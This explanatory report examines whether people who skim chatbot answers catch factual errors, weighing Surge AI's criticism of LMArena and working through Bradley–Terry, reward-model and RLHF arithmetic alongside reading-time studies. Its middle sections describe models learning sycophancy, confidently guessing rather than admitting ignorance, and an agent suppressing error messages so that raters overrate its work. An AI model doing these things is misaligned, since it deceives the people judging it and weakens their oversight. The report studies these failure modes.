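# Can people who skim chatbot answers judge whether they are true, and what does that mean for training?

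## The claim and how ratings become training signals

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. This first round of training makes a model fluent but not especially good at answering questions, so developers train it further. Much of this later training has relied on people's opinions. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer turns many such picks into a numerical signal and uses it to adjust the model until it gives the kind of answer people tend to pick. Visitors to public leaderboard websites make similar picks, which determine how the sites rank chatbots.

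The training signal depends on what raters notice. A rater here is anyone who judges chatbot answers, paid or unpaid. An answer can be clear, courteous, neatly laid out and false, and a rater who misses the error and picks that answer rewards the error. In December 2025, a company with a stake in the matter argued that this happens all the time on the public leaderboards.

### The two-second claim

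Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with human-made training data, criticized LMArena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena. Plushcap, a catalogue of company blogs, lists Surge's post as *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, dated 1 December 2025. Visitors to LMArena type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Surge wrote that in practice "random Internet users spend two seconds skimming, then click their favorite." It said these voters don't read carefully or check facts, so developers can climb the ranking by making answers longer and adding bold headers, bullet points and emojis. According to Surge, a fabricated answer that looks competent will then beat a correct one.

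Edwin Chen, Surge's founder and chief executive, repeated the charge that month in Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B Al company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini on the path* (2025). Of LMArena's voters he said, "They're skimming these responses for two seconds and picking whatever looks flashiest." He said much the same about ordinary ChatGPT users when a pop-up asks them to compare two responses. He also described pressure on developers to rank well. Business customers ask why a model ranks only fifth, and researchers had told him that they could get promoted only by climbing the leaderboard, even when they expected this to make the model worse.

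Surge's post contains no measurement of reading time, so "two seconds" is best read as a figure of speech until someone measures it. The post's main figure comes from the company's own review of 500 votes. Surge disagreed with 52% of them, but that doesn't show how long the voters looked at the answers.

Surge also has a commercial interest in the claim. In the interview, Chen said Surge sells preference labels, worked examples for models to imitate, grading rubrics, simulated work environments, and measurements of how well models are doing. Instead of leaderboards, he recommended evaluation by expert annotators of the kind Surge employs, who work through the code and double-check the equations. A developer who stopped trusting free votes would have a reason to buy more of this evaluation. Chen may still be right, but his word alone should not settle the question.

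### Arena's case for its voters

In an account of how its site works, LMArena gives a general defence of Arena based on voters' motives and knowledge. Voters are unpaid, so they have no financial reason to rush. They can call a tie, reject both answers, or leave without voting if they are unsure. They also judge answers to their own questions, and around 70% of each month's prompts are new. The company wrote that the voters include subject-matter experts, "people you can't hire through labeling firms", a fairly direct reply to firms like Surge.

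People who write their own prompts may be better placed than paid annotators to judge the answers. Someone who asks about her own work often knows what a right answer must contain, and she can check whether suggested code runs. A paid annotator may have no interest in the question. But people also ask chatbots questions because they do not know the answer, and in those cases having written the prompt does not help them spot a false one.

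It is hard to know how many voters are specialists. Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of Arena's founders, said in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026) that about a quarter of the site's users work in software, with single-digit percentages in fields such as medicine, law and finance. He added that the surveys behind such numbers have response bias. The company also infers who its users are from what they ask. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* groups the site's material under headings that include mathematics, medicine and healthcare, and legal and government work. But a question about a drug can come from a patient, who is not as well placed as a doctor to catch a wrong dose.

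Figures for abstention are also hard to interpret. Arena has reported more than 82 million votes and more than 700 million conversations, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This ratio could mean that users vote only when they have a view, or that most of them came for free access to good models. Many of the conversations are also with a single model, so there is no pair to judge.

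Readers of the Surge post argued the same points in a Hacker News thread that jumploops opened under the title *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. One wrote that he tests models on niche subjects he knows perfectly well, so that mistakes are easy to spot, and assumed others do the same. Another replied that there was no reason to think he was representative. A third pointed to LMArena's instructions, which tell visitors to pick the answer that best fits their needs. Someone who wants entertainment, or support for an argument, may follow that instruction and still vote for the less accurate answer. Such a vote becomes a problem only when someone later treats it as a judgement of truth.

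In July 2026, when Arena introduced a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, it acknowledged that checking claims by hand is slow and laborious, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct. This concedes part of Surge's point, but not its claims about two seconds or flashiness. Arena has its own commercial interest here, since its business depends on the value of its users' votes, and it reports annualised revenue of $100 million.

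### Four claims in one

Surge's charge runs together four statements that different kinds of evidence can confirm or refute:

1. Raters look at answers for only a few seconds.
2. They do not check facts.
3. Surface cues decide their choice. A surface cue is any feature a rater can see without checking content: length, formatting, a confident tone, the number of citations.
4. Training on such choices lowers factual accuracy, meaning that fewer of the checkable claims in a model's answers are true.

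Surge argues that voters spend too little time on answers to check facts, so they judge by appearance. These steps are less closely connected than Surge suggests. A nurse can recognise a wrong dose at a glance, so quick readers do not always miss errors. A careful reader can spend ten minutes on an answer, look nothing up and still be persuaded by a fluent mistake. If that is common, slowing raters down will not help much, and the rest of Surge's case would hold even if the two-second figure were wrong.

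The statement about surface cues needs particular care because people may vote for long answers for their additional content rather than their length. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change how an answer looks while keeping its content the same. The effect on training depends on how developers use the ratings, which can't be learned by watching voters.

### From a pick to a trained model

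The raw material is the pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers like comparisons because people find them easier to give consistently than marks out of ten. A single comparison carries very little information, however, and a pile of them has to become a set of scores before anyone can rank or train with it. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor A a score r_A and assumes that

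P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A's score is higher by 1. To fit the model, a statistician searches for the scores that make the collected comparisons most probable.

On a leaderboard, the competitors are the chatbots, and each gets one score. The people who run the site can add more terms to the same equation. LMSYS (2024), the Berkeley project from which Arena grew, added the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature gets its own coefficient, and the chatbot's score reflects what is left after the regression accounts for these features. This adjustment, called style control, corrects the ranking but doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes gets no benefit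 from it.

Training compares individual answers, and nobody can collect votes on every answer a model might give. Developers therefore build a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. They train it on pairs that people have already judged, adjusting it to reduce −log P(chosen beats rejected), with P given by the formula above. This raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the network had ranked the pair wrongly. After enough pairs, it can score answers no person has seen. Arena has built a reward model from millions of its own votes as an automatic substitute for voters, and reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models asked to act as judges.

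The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose that raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one in 73% of comparisons. A reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly will score the wrong answer one point higher. Training doesn't count this as an error, because the reward model is trained to predict which answer raters choose.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over many rounds. In its common form the algorithm maximises

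average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for its answers have moved during training, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what raters judged, and a chatbot free to wander will find odd answers that it overrates. It does not protect against preferences the raters really had. Nobody reads the new answers at this stage, so any habit the reward model has picked up from raters operates unsupervised, on far more text than the raters ever saw.

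RLHF is one of several training methods. Chen said in the interview that grading rubrics and automatic verifiers had become very important over the previous year. When a program can test whether an answer is right, developers have less need for people's impressions of it.

### Three groups of raters, four routes into training

Surge's charge concerns voters, the unpaid visitors who choose between anonymous answers on a public leaderboard. Much of the data that developers train on comes from annotators, who are paid to judge answers. Ordinary users also rate an answer now and then while trying to get something else done. These groups differ in ways that matter for catching errors. Annotators may be closely monitored. Chen said that Surge tracks its workers' keystrokes and how fast they respond, and has their work reviewed. Voters have no supervisor and may be voting out of curiosity or boredom.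 A user who meets a pop-up halfway through drafting a letter has an obvious reason to want it gone. A finding about one group is therefore little more than a reason to look for the same thing in the others.

AI companies buy annotators' judgements to train their models. Palazzolo and Weinberg reported in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* that companies such as Google and OpenAI hire outside firms to grade answers. This is the most direct route from ratings to training, because the buyer commissions the labels for that purpose and can specify what annotators must check.

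Chatbot products collect users' judgements through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and occasional side-by-side comparisons. Developers have disclosed less about how they use these judgements. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a backlash and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the summary in XAGI Labs' *ChatGPT responds to GlazeGate + LMArena responds to Cohere*. The phrase is vague, but it suggests that users' immediate reactions substantially influenced that version.

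Voters' judgements can be used as training data. LMArena released 140,000 conversations from its text leaderboard with *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, and anyone may train on them. It also shares some of the data it collects with the developers whose models it tests. On 2 October, Arena (2026) described training image generators on 5 million of its votes combined with explicit rubrics, which took one model to second place on its own image leaderboard. This shows that training on votes can help a model win votes, but it has little bearing on factual accuracy, because most people don't judge pictures by how accurate they are.

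Voters also influence models through rank alone. A developer can tune a model for the leaderboard, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4 Maverick. Mark Zuckerberg said it was "relatively easy" to get that version near the top (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer can also submit several versions privately and see which one voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study reported by The Decoder, counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the site between January and March 2025. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the study's data and its account of LMArena's policies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but it does not dispute that developers test unreleased models there. In its general defence of the site, LMArena presents this testing as a benefit because developers learn which phrasing people consider more helpful and which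 tone feels more human.

In the Hacker News thread, one commenter doubted that any large developer except Meta still trained on Arena votes. Another thought none ever had, but that labs did aim for a high ranking. Neither offered evidence. Even if the second commenter is right, voters' tastes can still influence the models, because a developer can test many versions and release the one voters like best.

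## What theory predicts when raters miss errors

Training data built from ratings contains some mistakes, because raters sometimes misread the question, click the wrong button or overlook a false date. Random errors average out over enough ratings. But if many raters make mistakes in the same direction, collecting more ratings doesn't remove this shared bias and only measures the biased result more precisely.

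### Random error and shared bias

Suppose 101 raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the right one. On average about 61 will pick it, and that number typically varies by about five either way. The right answer needs 51 votes, so it loses only when its count falls more than ten below average, which is about twice the typical variation. The majority therefore picks the right answer about 98% of the time.

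If each rater is right only 45% of the time, the same majority is right about 16% of the time. Adding more such raters makes the majority less accurate, and with 1,001 of them it is almost never right. A rater who knows nothing and tosses a coin is right half the time, so ignorance alone does not explain accuracy below 50%. Something must lead raters to favour the wrong answer, such as a surface cue.

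A separate problem is that raters can fail to be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask whether the strain of distressing work could change what annotators prefer, but their arithmetic applies to any shared influence. Suppose the influence affects a fifth of the ratings and makes each of those 15 percentage points more likely to favor a certain kind of answer. That kind of answer's overall vote share then rises by 3 points, however many ratings the developer buys. A rise from 50% to 53% gives it an advantage of about 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry score.

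Raters who work under the same conditions also tend to give similar ratings, so each adds less new information. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise but does not shift it up or down. These figures are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

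Reward models remain fairly accurate when their training labels contain random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this using RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better answer. Guessing scores about 50%. A reward model scored 80% when trained with a quarter of its labels randomized, 76% with half randomized, and 53% with all randomized. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and on the harder chat questions.

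A developer who knows how often labels are randomly flipped can correct for it. Suppose careful raters would choose an answer 90% of the time, but a fifth of all labels get flipped by accident. The recorded share falls to 74%, so most labels still favor the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for removing this effect during training, and notes that it fails at a flip rate of 50%, when the labels contain no information. The formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, so it will not repair the data if raters make most of their mistakes on polished wrong answers.

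Real preference data probably violates this assumption. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 320,000 human comparisons, are noisy. It argues that noise in such data typically depends on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous ones. Raters can disagree without missing a factual error, since two people can reasonably prefer different answers. But raters probably also miss more errors on complex prompts.

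### One polished mistake against one plain truth

Take a single pair. Answer A is polished but wrong, and answer B is plain but right. A share q of raters catch the error, and all of them choose B. The others see two answers that look equally sound, and they choose A with probability s. Then

P(A wins) = (1 − q) × s.

Averaged over many errors, q is the catch rate, the share of factual errors that raters notice. s measures how strongly polish sways raters who miss the error. If s is 0.7, A wins most of the votes unless q exceeds about 29%. If only 10% of raters catch the error, A wins 63% of the votes, and a reward model that fits those votes scores the wrong answer about 0.53 higher.

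Now suppose the raters who miss the error are indifferent to polish, so s is 0.5. If 10% of raters catch the error, A gets 45% of the votes, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.20 in favour of the right answer. The raters are as inattentive as before, but those who miss the error split evenly, so the few who catch it decide the result. With 101 such raters, the majority picks the right answer about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 it nearly always does.

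The table gives the learned gap for other values. A positive number favours the wrong answer.

| Share of unaware raters who choose A (s) | 10% catch the error | 30% catch it | 50% catch it | Catch rate at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.20 | −0.62 | −1.10 | 0% |
| 70% | +0.53 | −0.04 | −0.62 | 29% |
| 90% | +1.45 | +0.53 | −0.20 | 44% |

Surge's claim that voters don't check facts is therefore not enough to show that they reward false answers, because s must also be well above one half. Even a 40% catch rate doesn't prevent raters from rewarding false answers overall when polish sways nine in ten of the remaining raters. Only experiments can measure q and s for each group of raters.

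The example leaves out several cases. A rater may catch a trivial error and still reasonably prefer A. Many pairs have no error, or an error in both answers, and appearance then has more influence on the vote. If both answers are right and s is 0.7, the reward model learns a gap of 0.85 in favour of the polished one. That is harmless for that pair, but the reward model applies the same preference to other pairs, including those in which the polished answer is wrong.

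### What optimisation adds

A gap of 0.53 corresponds to a modest majority of raters, but training can greatly amplify it. If β is the penalty weight in the RLHF objective, the ideal trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are exp(gap/β) times what they were before training. For a gap of 0.53, the wrong answer becomes about 2.9 times as likely relative to the right one when β is 0.5, and about 200 times as likely when β is 0.1.

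The same multiplication helps when raters favor the right answer. The indifferent raters produced a gap of only 0.20, but with β at 0.1 this raises the odds of the right answer more than sevenfold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find a similar boundary in *Rate or Fate?* for a checker that marks single answers right or wrong. In their model, training raises accuracy as long as the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones. The checker's errors then slow learning but don't change where it ends up. If the checker approves wrong answers more often, training makes the model worse until wrong answers take over. Experiments that used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python code reproduced the boundary.

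This result is reassuring about careless raters, but it treats all wrong answers alike. A checker can be better than chance on average and still reliably miss certain mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested naturally occurring errors in automatic code checks and found that training did not amplify wrong solutions overall, as Rad and colleagues would predict. But close to half of the reward the checks gave wrongly went to real bugs, which were concentrated on certain tasks. Human raters could have the same problem if they catch most errors but miss the well-presented ones.

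To see what happens then, write the reward as a sum of two parts:

reward = a × accuracy + b × style.

Accuracy and style are each measured in standard deviations from the chatbot's average on a given prompt, and ρ is the correlation between them. The raters determine a and b through the reward model, while ρ depends on whether the chatbot's better-looking answers also tend to be its more accurate ones. The covariance between accuracy and reward is a + ρb, so choosing answers for their reward raises accuracy only if a + ρb is positive.

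The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If accuracy and style follow a joint normal distribution and the answers are independent draws, the expected change in accuracy is

E_N × (a + ρb) / √(a² + b² + 2ρab),

where E_N is the expected largest value among N standard normal draws, about 1.77 for N = 16. Suppose that raters respond weakly to accuracy and strongly to style, with a = 0.2 and b = 1. If accuracy and style are unrelated, keeping the best of 16 answers raises accuracy by about 0.35 standard deviations. At ρ = −0.3 it lowers accuracy by about 0.18. In both cases style improves by about 1.73 standard deviations, so the chosen answers will look much better whether or not they are more accurate.

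In the second case, stronger selection lowers accuracy further, and the drop grows to about 0.34 standard deviations with 1,000 candidates. RLHF behaves similarly under these assumptions, shifting average accuracy by (a + ρb)/β.

Even raters who care five times as much about style as about accuracy can thus improve a model's accuracy, provided its stylish answers are not noticeably less accurate than its plain ones. With these weights, accuracy falls only if ρ, the correlation between style and accuracy, is below −0.2. The correlation could plausibly be negative on questions that the model can't answer, where a confident invention looks better than an admission of ignorance. It could just as plausibly be positive elsewhere, because an answer that works through a problem in clear steps may be both tidier and more often right. ρ may also be higher when raters compare different chatbots than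 when they compare answers from one chatbot, if stronger models tend to write better and give more accurate answers. A leaderboard could then rank models in roughly the right order of accuracy even though the same votes would be a poor training signal.

Real answers don't follow a normal distribution, and a reward model's weights may change on unusual text. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that needs fewer assumptions. They study sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under light training, a behaviour becomes more common when it covaries positively with reward among the starting model's answers. The condition on a + ρb is the special case in which reward is a weighted sum. Under heavier training, the relevant covariance is with an exponential function of reward, so a few very high-scoring answers can change whether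 the behaviour becomes more or less common. Training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never gives the bad answer.

Shapira and colleagues also show that counting how many pairs raters get wrong can mislead. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average log-odds of those choices determines whether right or wrong answers get the higher average reward. Suppose the wrong answer wins 60% of the votes in each of nine pairs, but only 2% in a tenth, where the mistake is obvious. Right answers then come out slightly ahead on average, because the tenth pair's log-odds are extreme enough to outweigh the other nine. A few obvious errors that everybody rejects can therefore have a surprisingly large effect on what a reward model learns.

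To test the theory, they gave publicly available reward models sets of answers that either endorsed or corrected a user's mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When they used best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as predicted. The experiment supports the theory's account of how optimising for a given reward affects sycophancy. It doesn't establish that raters' bias caused the reward models to favour agreement, because the models may instead have been unable to recognise a correct answer.

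Shapira and colleagues add a conjecture that is relevant to Arena's defence of its voters. They expect training to produce more sycophancy when the people who wrote the prompts also judge the answers, because someone with a misconception may favour the answer that matches it, and a separate rater is less likely to share it. They have not tested this. If they are right, voters who came with a mistaken belief would judge the answers to their own questions worse than strangers would.

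### When raters see only part of what matters

So far, this report has treated q as a given. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) offer an account of why raters miss things and what a model learns as a result. Their rater sees only part of what an AI system did and forms a belief about the rest. She uses that belief to estimate how good each of two performances is, then chooses between them with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons and a fixed relation between what happens and what the rater sees, standard RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to her.

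In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install some software, and the rater reads only a log. The installation may fail and produce an error message, which the agent can suppress. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater does not know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers this log to one with an error in it, and training teaches the agent to suppress error messages. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The behaviour looks better to the rater than the behaviour that is actually best, and she overestimates it more. The agent does not have to intend to deceive for the definition to apply.

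A more suspicious rater creates a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the rater finds tiresome to read. If she tends to interpret silence as a sign that the agent skipped the job, training teaches the agent to produce the long log. She now has a more accurate picture of the work, but the result is worse for her. The paper calls this overjustification, and proves that whenever RLHF settles on the behaviour that looks best and the truly best behaviour looks worse, at least one of the two problems must be present.

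A reader can usually see all of a chatbot's answer but not whether its claims are true, and if she skims, she misses some of the claims too. Suppose she values a right answer at +1, a wrong one at −1, and an admission of ignorance at 0. On some obscure subject, the chatbot's confident guesses are right 30% of the time, so a guess is worth −0.4 on average. If she believes such guesses are right 80% of the time, she will value them at +0.6 on average. RLHF uses her estimate rather than the true value, so it will favour guessing over admitting ignorance.

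She could avoid this mistake without checking any individual guess if she knew that such guesses were usually wrong. Lang and colleagues make the same point more generally. A rater who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly about it, would on average value its behaviour correctly even if they could observe nothing. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but it suggests that telling raters about a model's typical errors could help even when nobody has time to verify each claim.

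In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues tried correcting the ratings afterwards instead of changing the raters. They assumed that the developer knows what the rater sees and believes. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of the simulations. The corrected method found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Correction can fail because some facts don't affect the ratings. If a true answer and a false one look identical to every rater, no number of comparisons between them will show which is true.

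The correction also needs a description of what raters believe, and nobody has one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further but acknowledges that modelling those beliefs precisely isn't realistic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that adding parameters to a single noise model of annotators won't be enough to account for their systematic inconsistencies, because different kinds of inconsistency need different treatments.

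### What a quick choice reveals

A website can record how long a rater takes at almost no cost. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this information to estimate how strong a preference is. They borrow the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy impressions of two options until the balance tips far enough towards one of them. Let d be how much better one answer seems to the rater, and c how much evidence she wants before deciding. Then

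P(she picks the better-seeming answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2cd)),

average decision time = c × tanh(cd) / d.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the gap multiplied by 2c. Under the second, raters decide faster when their preference is clearer. With c = 1, a rater chooses the better-seeming answer 98% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99.8% of the time when it is 3. It would take a great many votes to tell these gaps apart, but the average decision times, 0.48 and 0.33 in the model's units, are much easier to distinguish. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward functions, adding response times greatly reduces the error in estimating strong preferences.

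Most of their evidence on realistic data concerns images, which people take in quickly. A long chatbot answer takes time to read before a rater can judge it, and that time depends on the text. Raters also differ in speed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one annotator. On artificial data, the method matched a standard Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as many comparisons. However, those response times were simulated, and the test on language used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

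Other work relaxes the assumptions about raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) allows raters to have different preferences, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of how people decide.

A fast vote can also come from someone who doesn't much care. If the gap stays at 2 but the rater wants half as much evidence, so that c is 0.5, her average time falls from 0.48 to 0.19 and she picks the better-seeming answer only 88% of the time. This haste adds random error, which many votes can overcome. It would show up if the same person judged the same pair twice, because her choices would sometimes differ.

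The answer that seems better may still be wrong. Suppose the wrong answer seems better by 0.5 because the rater likes its layout and can't tell that its main claim is false. With c = 1, she chooses it 73% of the time. If she doubles her caution to c = 2, she takes about three times as long and chooses it 88% of the time. She spends the extra time collecting more of the same impressions, which on average favour the wrong answer. More time helps if she uses it to look something up, because that can change which answer seems better.

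A developer therefore cannot tell from response times alone whether a quick voter recognised an error or merely liked the bullet points. A reward model trained on response times as well as choices would reproduce the voter's preference more accurately in either case, even when the voter preferred a well-formatted wrong answer.

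## How long raters look and what they read

People can form an impression of a page in two seconds, but at an average reading speed they can read only about eight words in that time. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300.

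### What two seconds allows

In the largest study of how paid annotators read, described below, the two answers in a pair averaged 272 words combined. The table shows how long a pair of that length would take to read at several speeds. The speeds for skimming and scanning come from Carver, who thought that readers switch between five distinct speeds. Brysbaert later found no evidence for distinct speeds beyond the difference between reading a text and scanning it for a word. According to a review Brysbaert cites, nobody can exceed the speed in the last row without a severe loss of understanding.

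| Way of reading | Words a minute | Words in two seconds | Time for a 272-word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 6 | 93 seconds |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 8 | 69 seconds |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 10 | 54 seconds |
| Skimming for ideas (Carver) | 450 | 15 | 36 seconds |
| Scanning for a word (Carver) | 650 | 22 | 25 seconds |
| Upper limit | 1,000 | 33 | 16 seconds |

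A rater would have to read more than 8,000 words a minute to finish the whole pair of answers in two seconds. Many chatbot answers are longer than these. An average reader would need almost three and a half minutes to read two 400-word answers, and people reading English as a second language are slower.

If Surge's figure is right, voters hardly read the answers. A reader's eyes stop four or five times a second and take in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. In two seconds, a voter has eight to ten stops to divide between two answers. She can see which one is longer and which has headings, and she may catch a wrong name in an opening line, but she has almost no chance of noticing a wrong dose in the third paragraph.

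Reading is probably slower still when people are looking for mistakes. Brysbaert describes old speed tests in which students had to mark a word that did not fit the rest of a short paragraph. They read very easy paragraphs at about 309 words a minute. They read college-level text at 212 words a minute on one test, and on another at 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, a 272-word pair takes just over two minutes. The harder vocabulary accounts for some of the slowdown. But these students only had to find words that made no sense in context, and a false date is probably harder to spot because it usually fits.

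### How long voters take

Arena has published some timings, but for votes on websites rather than text. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) released comparisons from the part of Arena where visitors ask two anonymous models to build a web page or game and then vote on the results. In 6,858 comparisons from July 2026, the median time between the models' last message and the vote was 188 seconds, and the mean was 230.

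These numbers can't refute Surge, because Chi and colleagues kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. The median of the remaining votes would be the same whether the filter had removed a handful of two-second votes or thousands. Trying out a game also takes longer than glancing at two paragraphs. Still, thousands of unpaid visitors in one month spent at least a minute on a comparison, so not all voters on this part of the site click within seconds.

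No comparable timings for votes on text answers have turned up, so the two-second figure remains an assertion. Arena could test it by publishing the full distribution of voting times, including the fast ones. Those times would depend on when timing starts, because chatbots usually display an answer as they write it. A voter who clicks two seconds after the last word appears may have been reading for half a minute.

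### What paid annotators read

Much more is known about paid annotators. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what they read by showing them blurred text that became legible only where they pointed the mouse. The 300 participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each judged ten pairs of answers, and three participants judged each pair. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, after the researchers left out the longest tenth of the material.

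On average, the mouse stopped on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompt. A word counted only if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, so participants may have read some of the other 45% of each answer. Even people who follow every sentence pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". De Langis and colleagues expected well under 100% even from careful participants.

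It is more telling where the skipped words were. Participants rarely skipped anything near the start of an answer, but they skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they went on to reject. They skipped an average of 22 words in rejected answers and 16 in chosen ones, although the rejected answers were slightly shorter. (These counts must use a narrower definition than the 55% figure, which would leave about 60 words per answer.)

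The researchers suspect that annotators recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. This is sensible when an answer is off topic, but it works less well when two answers differ on a fact, because annotators may reject a plain answer before reaching the last sentence, where it gets the crucial detail right. They also pay less attention to a late error in the winning answer than to an early one.

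Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected answer in 25%, and to the prompt in 26%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last, which the researchers interpret as a final check before submitting. Such a check can expose a contradiction within the answer, but not a false claim that the reader has no independent reason to doubt. Only about 18% of reading paths went back and forth between the two answers, as someone might to compare them claim by claim.

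How long participants took is less certain. De Langis and colleagues report 315 milliseconds per word for raters who agreed with each other and 338 for those who disagreed. If these averages include every word in the two answers, participants spent roughly a minute and a half on an average pair, not counting the prompt. If they include only the words on which the mouse stopped, the total is closer to 50 seconds. Either figure is more than twenty times Surge's two seconds. Participants rarely chose without reading. They covered less than 10% of the words in only 1.9% of trials, which the researchers discarded.

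Time spent on a passage does not show what the reader thought of it. In one example from PreferRead, a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other discusses mayonnaise as a condiment, then claims it is used as a weapon. The annotator spent unusually long on that claim and then chose that answer. She may have found the claim funny or thought it didn't matter for a question about burgers. Someone looking only at her reading record might have concluded that she had noticed the error and would choose the other answer.

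### Why agreement is not accuracy

PreferRead has no independent check on which answers were true, so the researchers compared reading behaviour with agreement between raters. Agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants matched the label in the original dataset 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

Raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had covered 57%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming need not harm annotation quality. That conclusion is reasonable if quality means consistency, but it does not extend to accuracy, because people who skim in the same way can miss the same error.

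Raters can agree with each other without being right, as the polished wrong answer and the plain right answer from the previous section show. Suppose that raters who catch the error choose the right answer, and 90% of those who miss it choose the polished one. If only 10% of raters catch the error, the wrong answer wins 81% of the votes, and two randomly chosen raters agree 69% of the time. If more careful reading raises the catch rate to 40%, the wrong answer's share falls to 54%, but agreement also drops, to 50%. At a catch rate of 80%, most raters choose the right answer and agreement is back at 70%, so a developer who saw only the agreement figures could not tell this group from the first.

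The other links between reading and agreement have the same limitation. Raters who agreed re-read more, while those who disagreed followed longer paths and moved back and forth between the answers more. The researchers associate the back-and-forth movement with indecision. Some of these raters may have been unable to choose between two equally good answers, and others may have been the only ones to notice that the answers contradicted each other, but PreferRead can't distinguish these cases.

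### How the interface changes reading

The minute and a half probably overstates the attention people normally give chatbot answers. Participants were told to read both answers carefully, and they had agreed to let the researchers record their mouse movements. The answers were also blurred until participants made an effort to reveal them, whereas a visitor to an ordinary website can glance at the shape of two answers and click.

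Moving the mouse also takes time. Participants spent an average of 315 to 338 milliseconds on each word, or about 178 to 190 words a minute if the averages include every word. That is a fifth to a quarter slower than Brysbaert's average. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, seven people complained that the method slowed them down and eight spoke well of it. Some of those eight thought it helped them concentrate, which is another reason not to treat the participants' behaviour as typical.

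Blurring could raise or lower coverage. People can't glance ahead, so they may point at words they would normally take in from the corner of an eye. They may also stop partway through a long answer that they would have skimmed to the end if the text had been visible. The tendency to read the beginning more closely than the end is easier to trust, because it also appears in eye-tracking studies of unblurred text.

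### What eye-tracking adds

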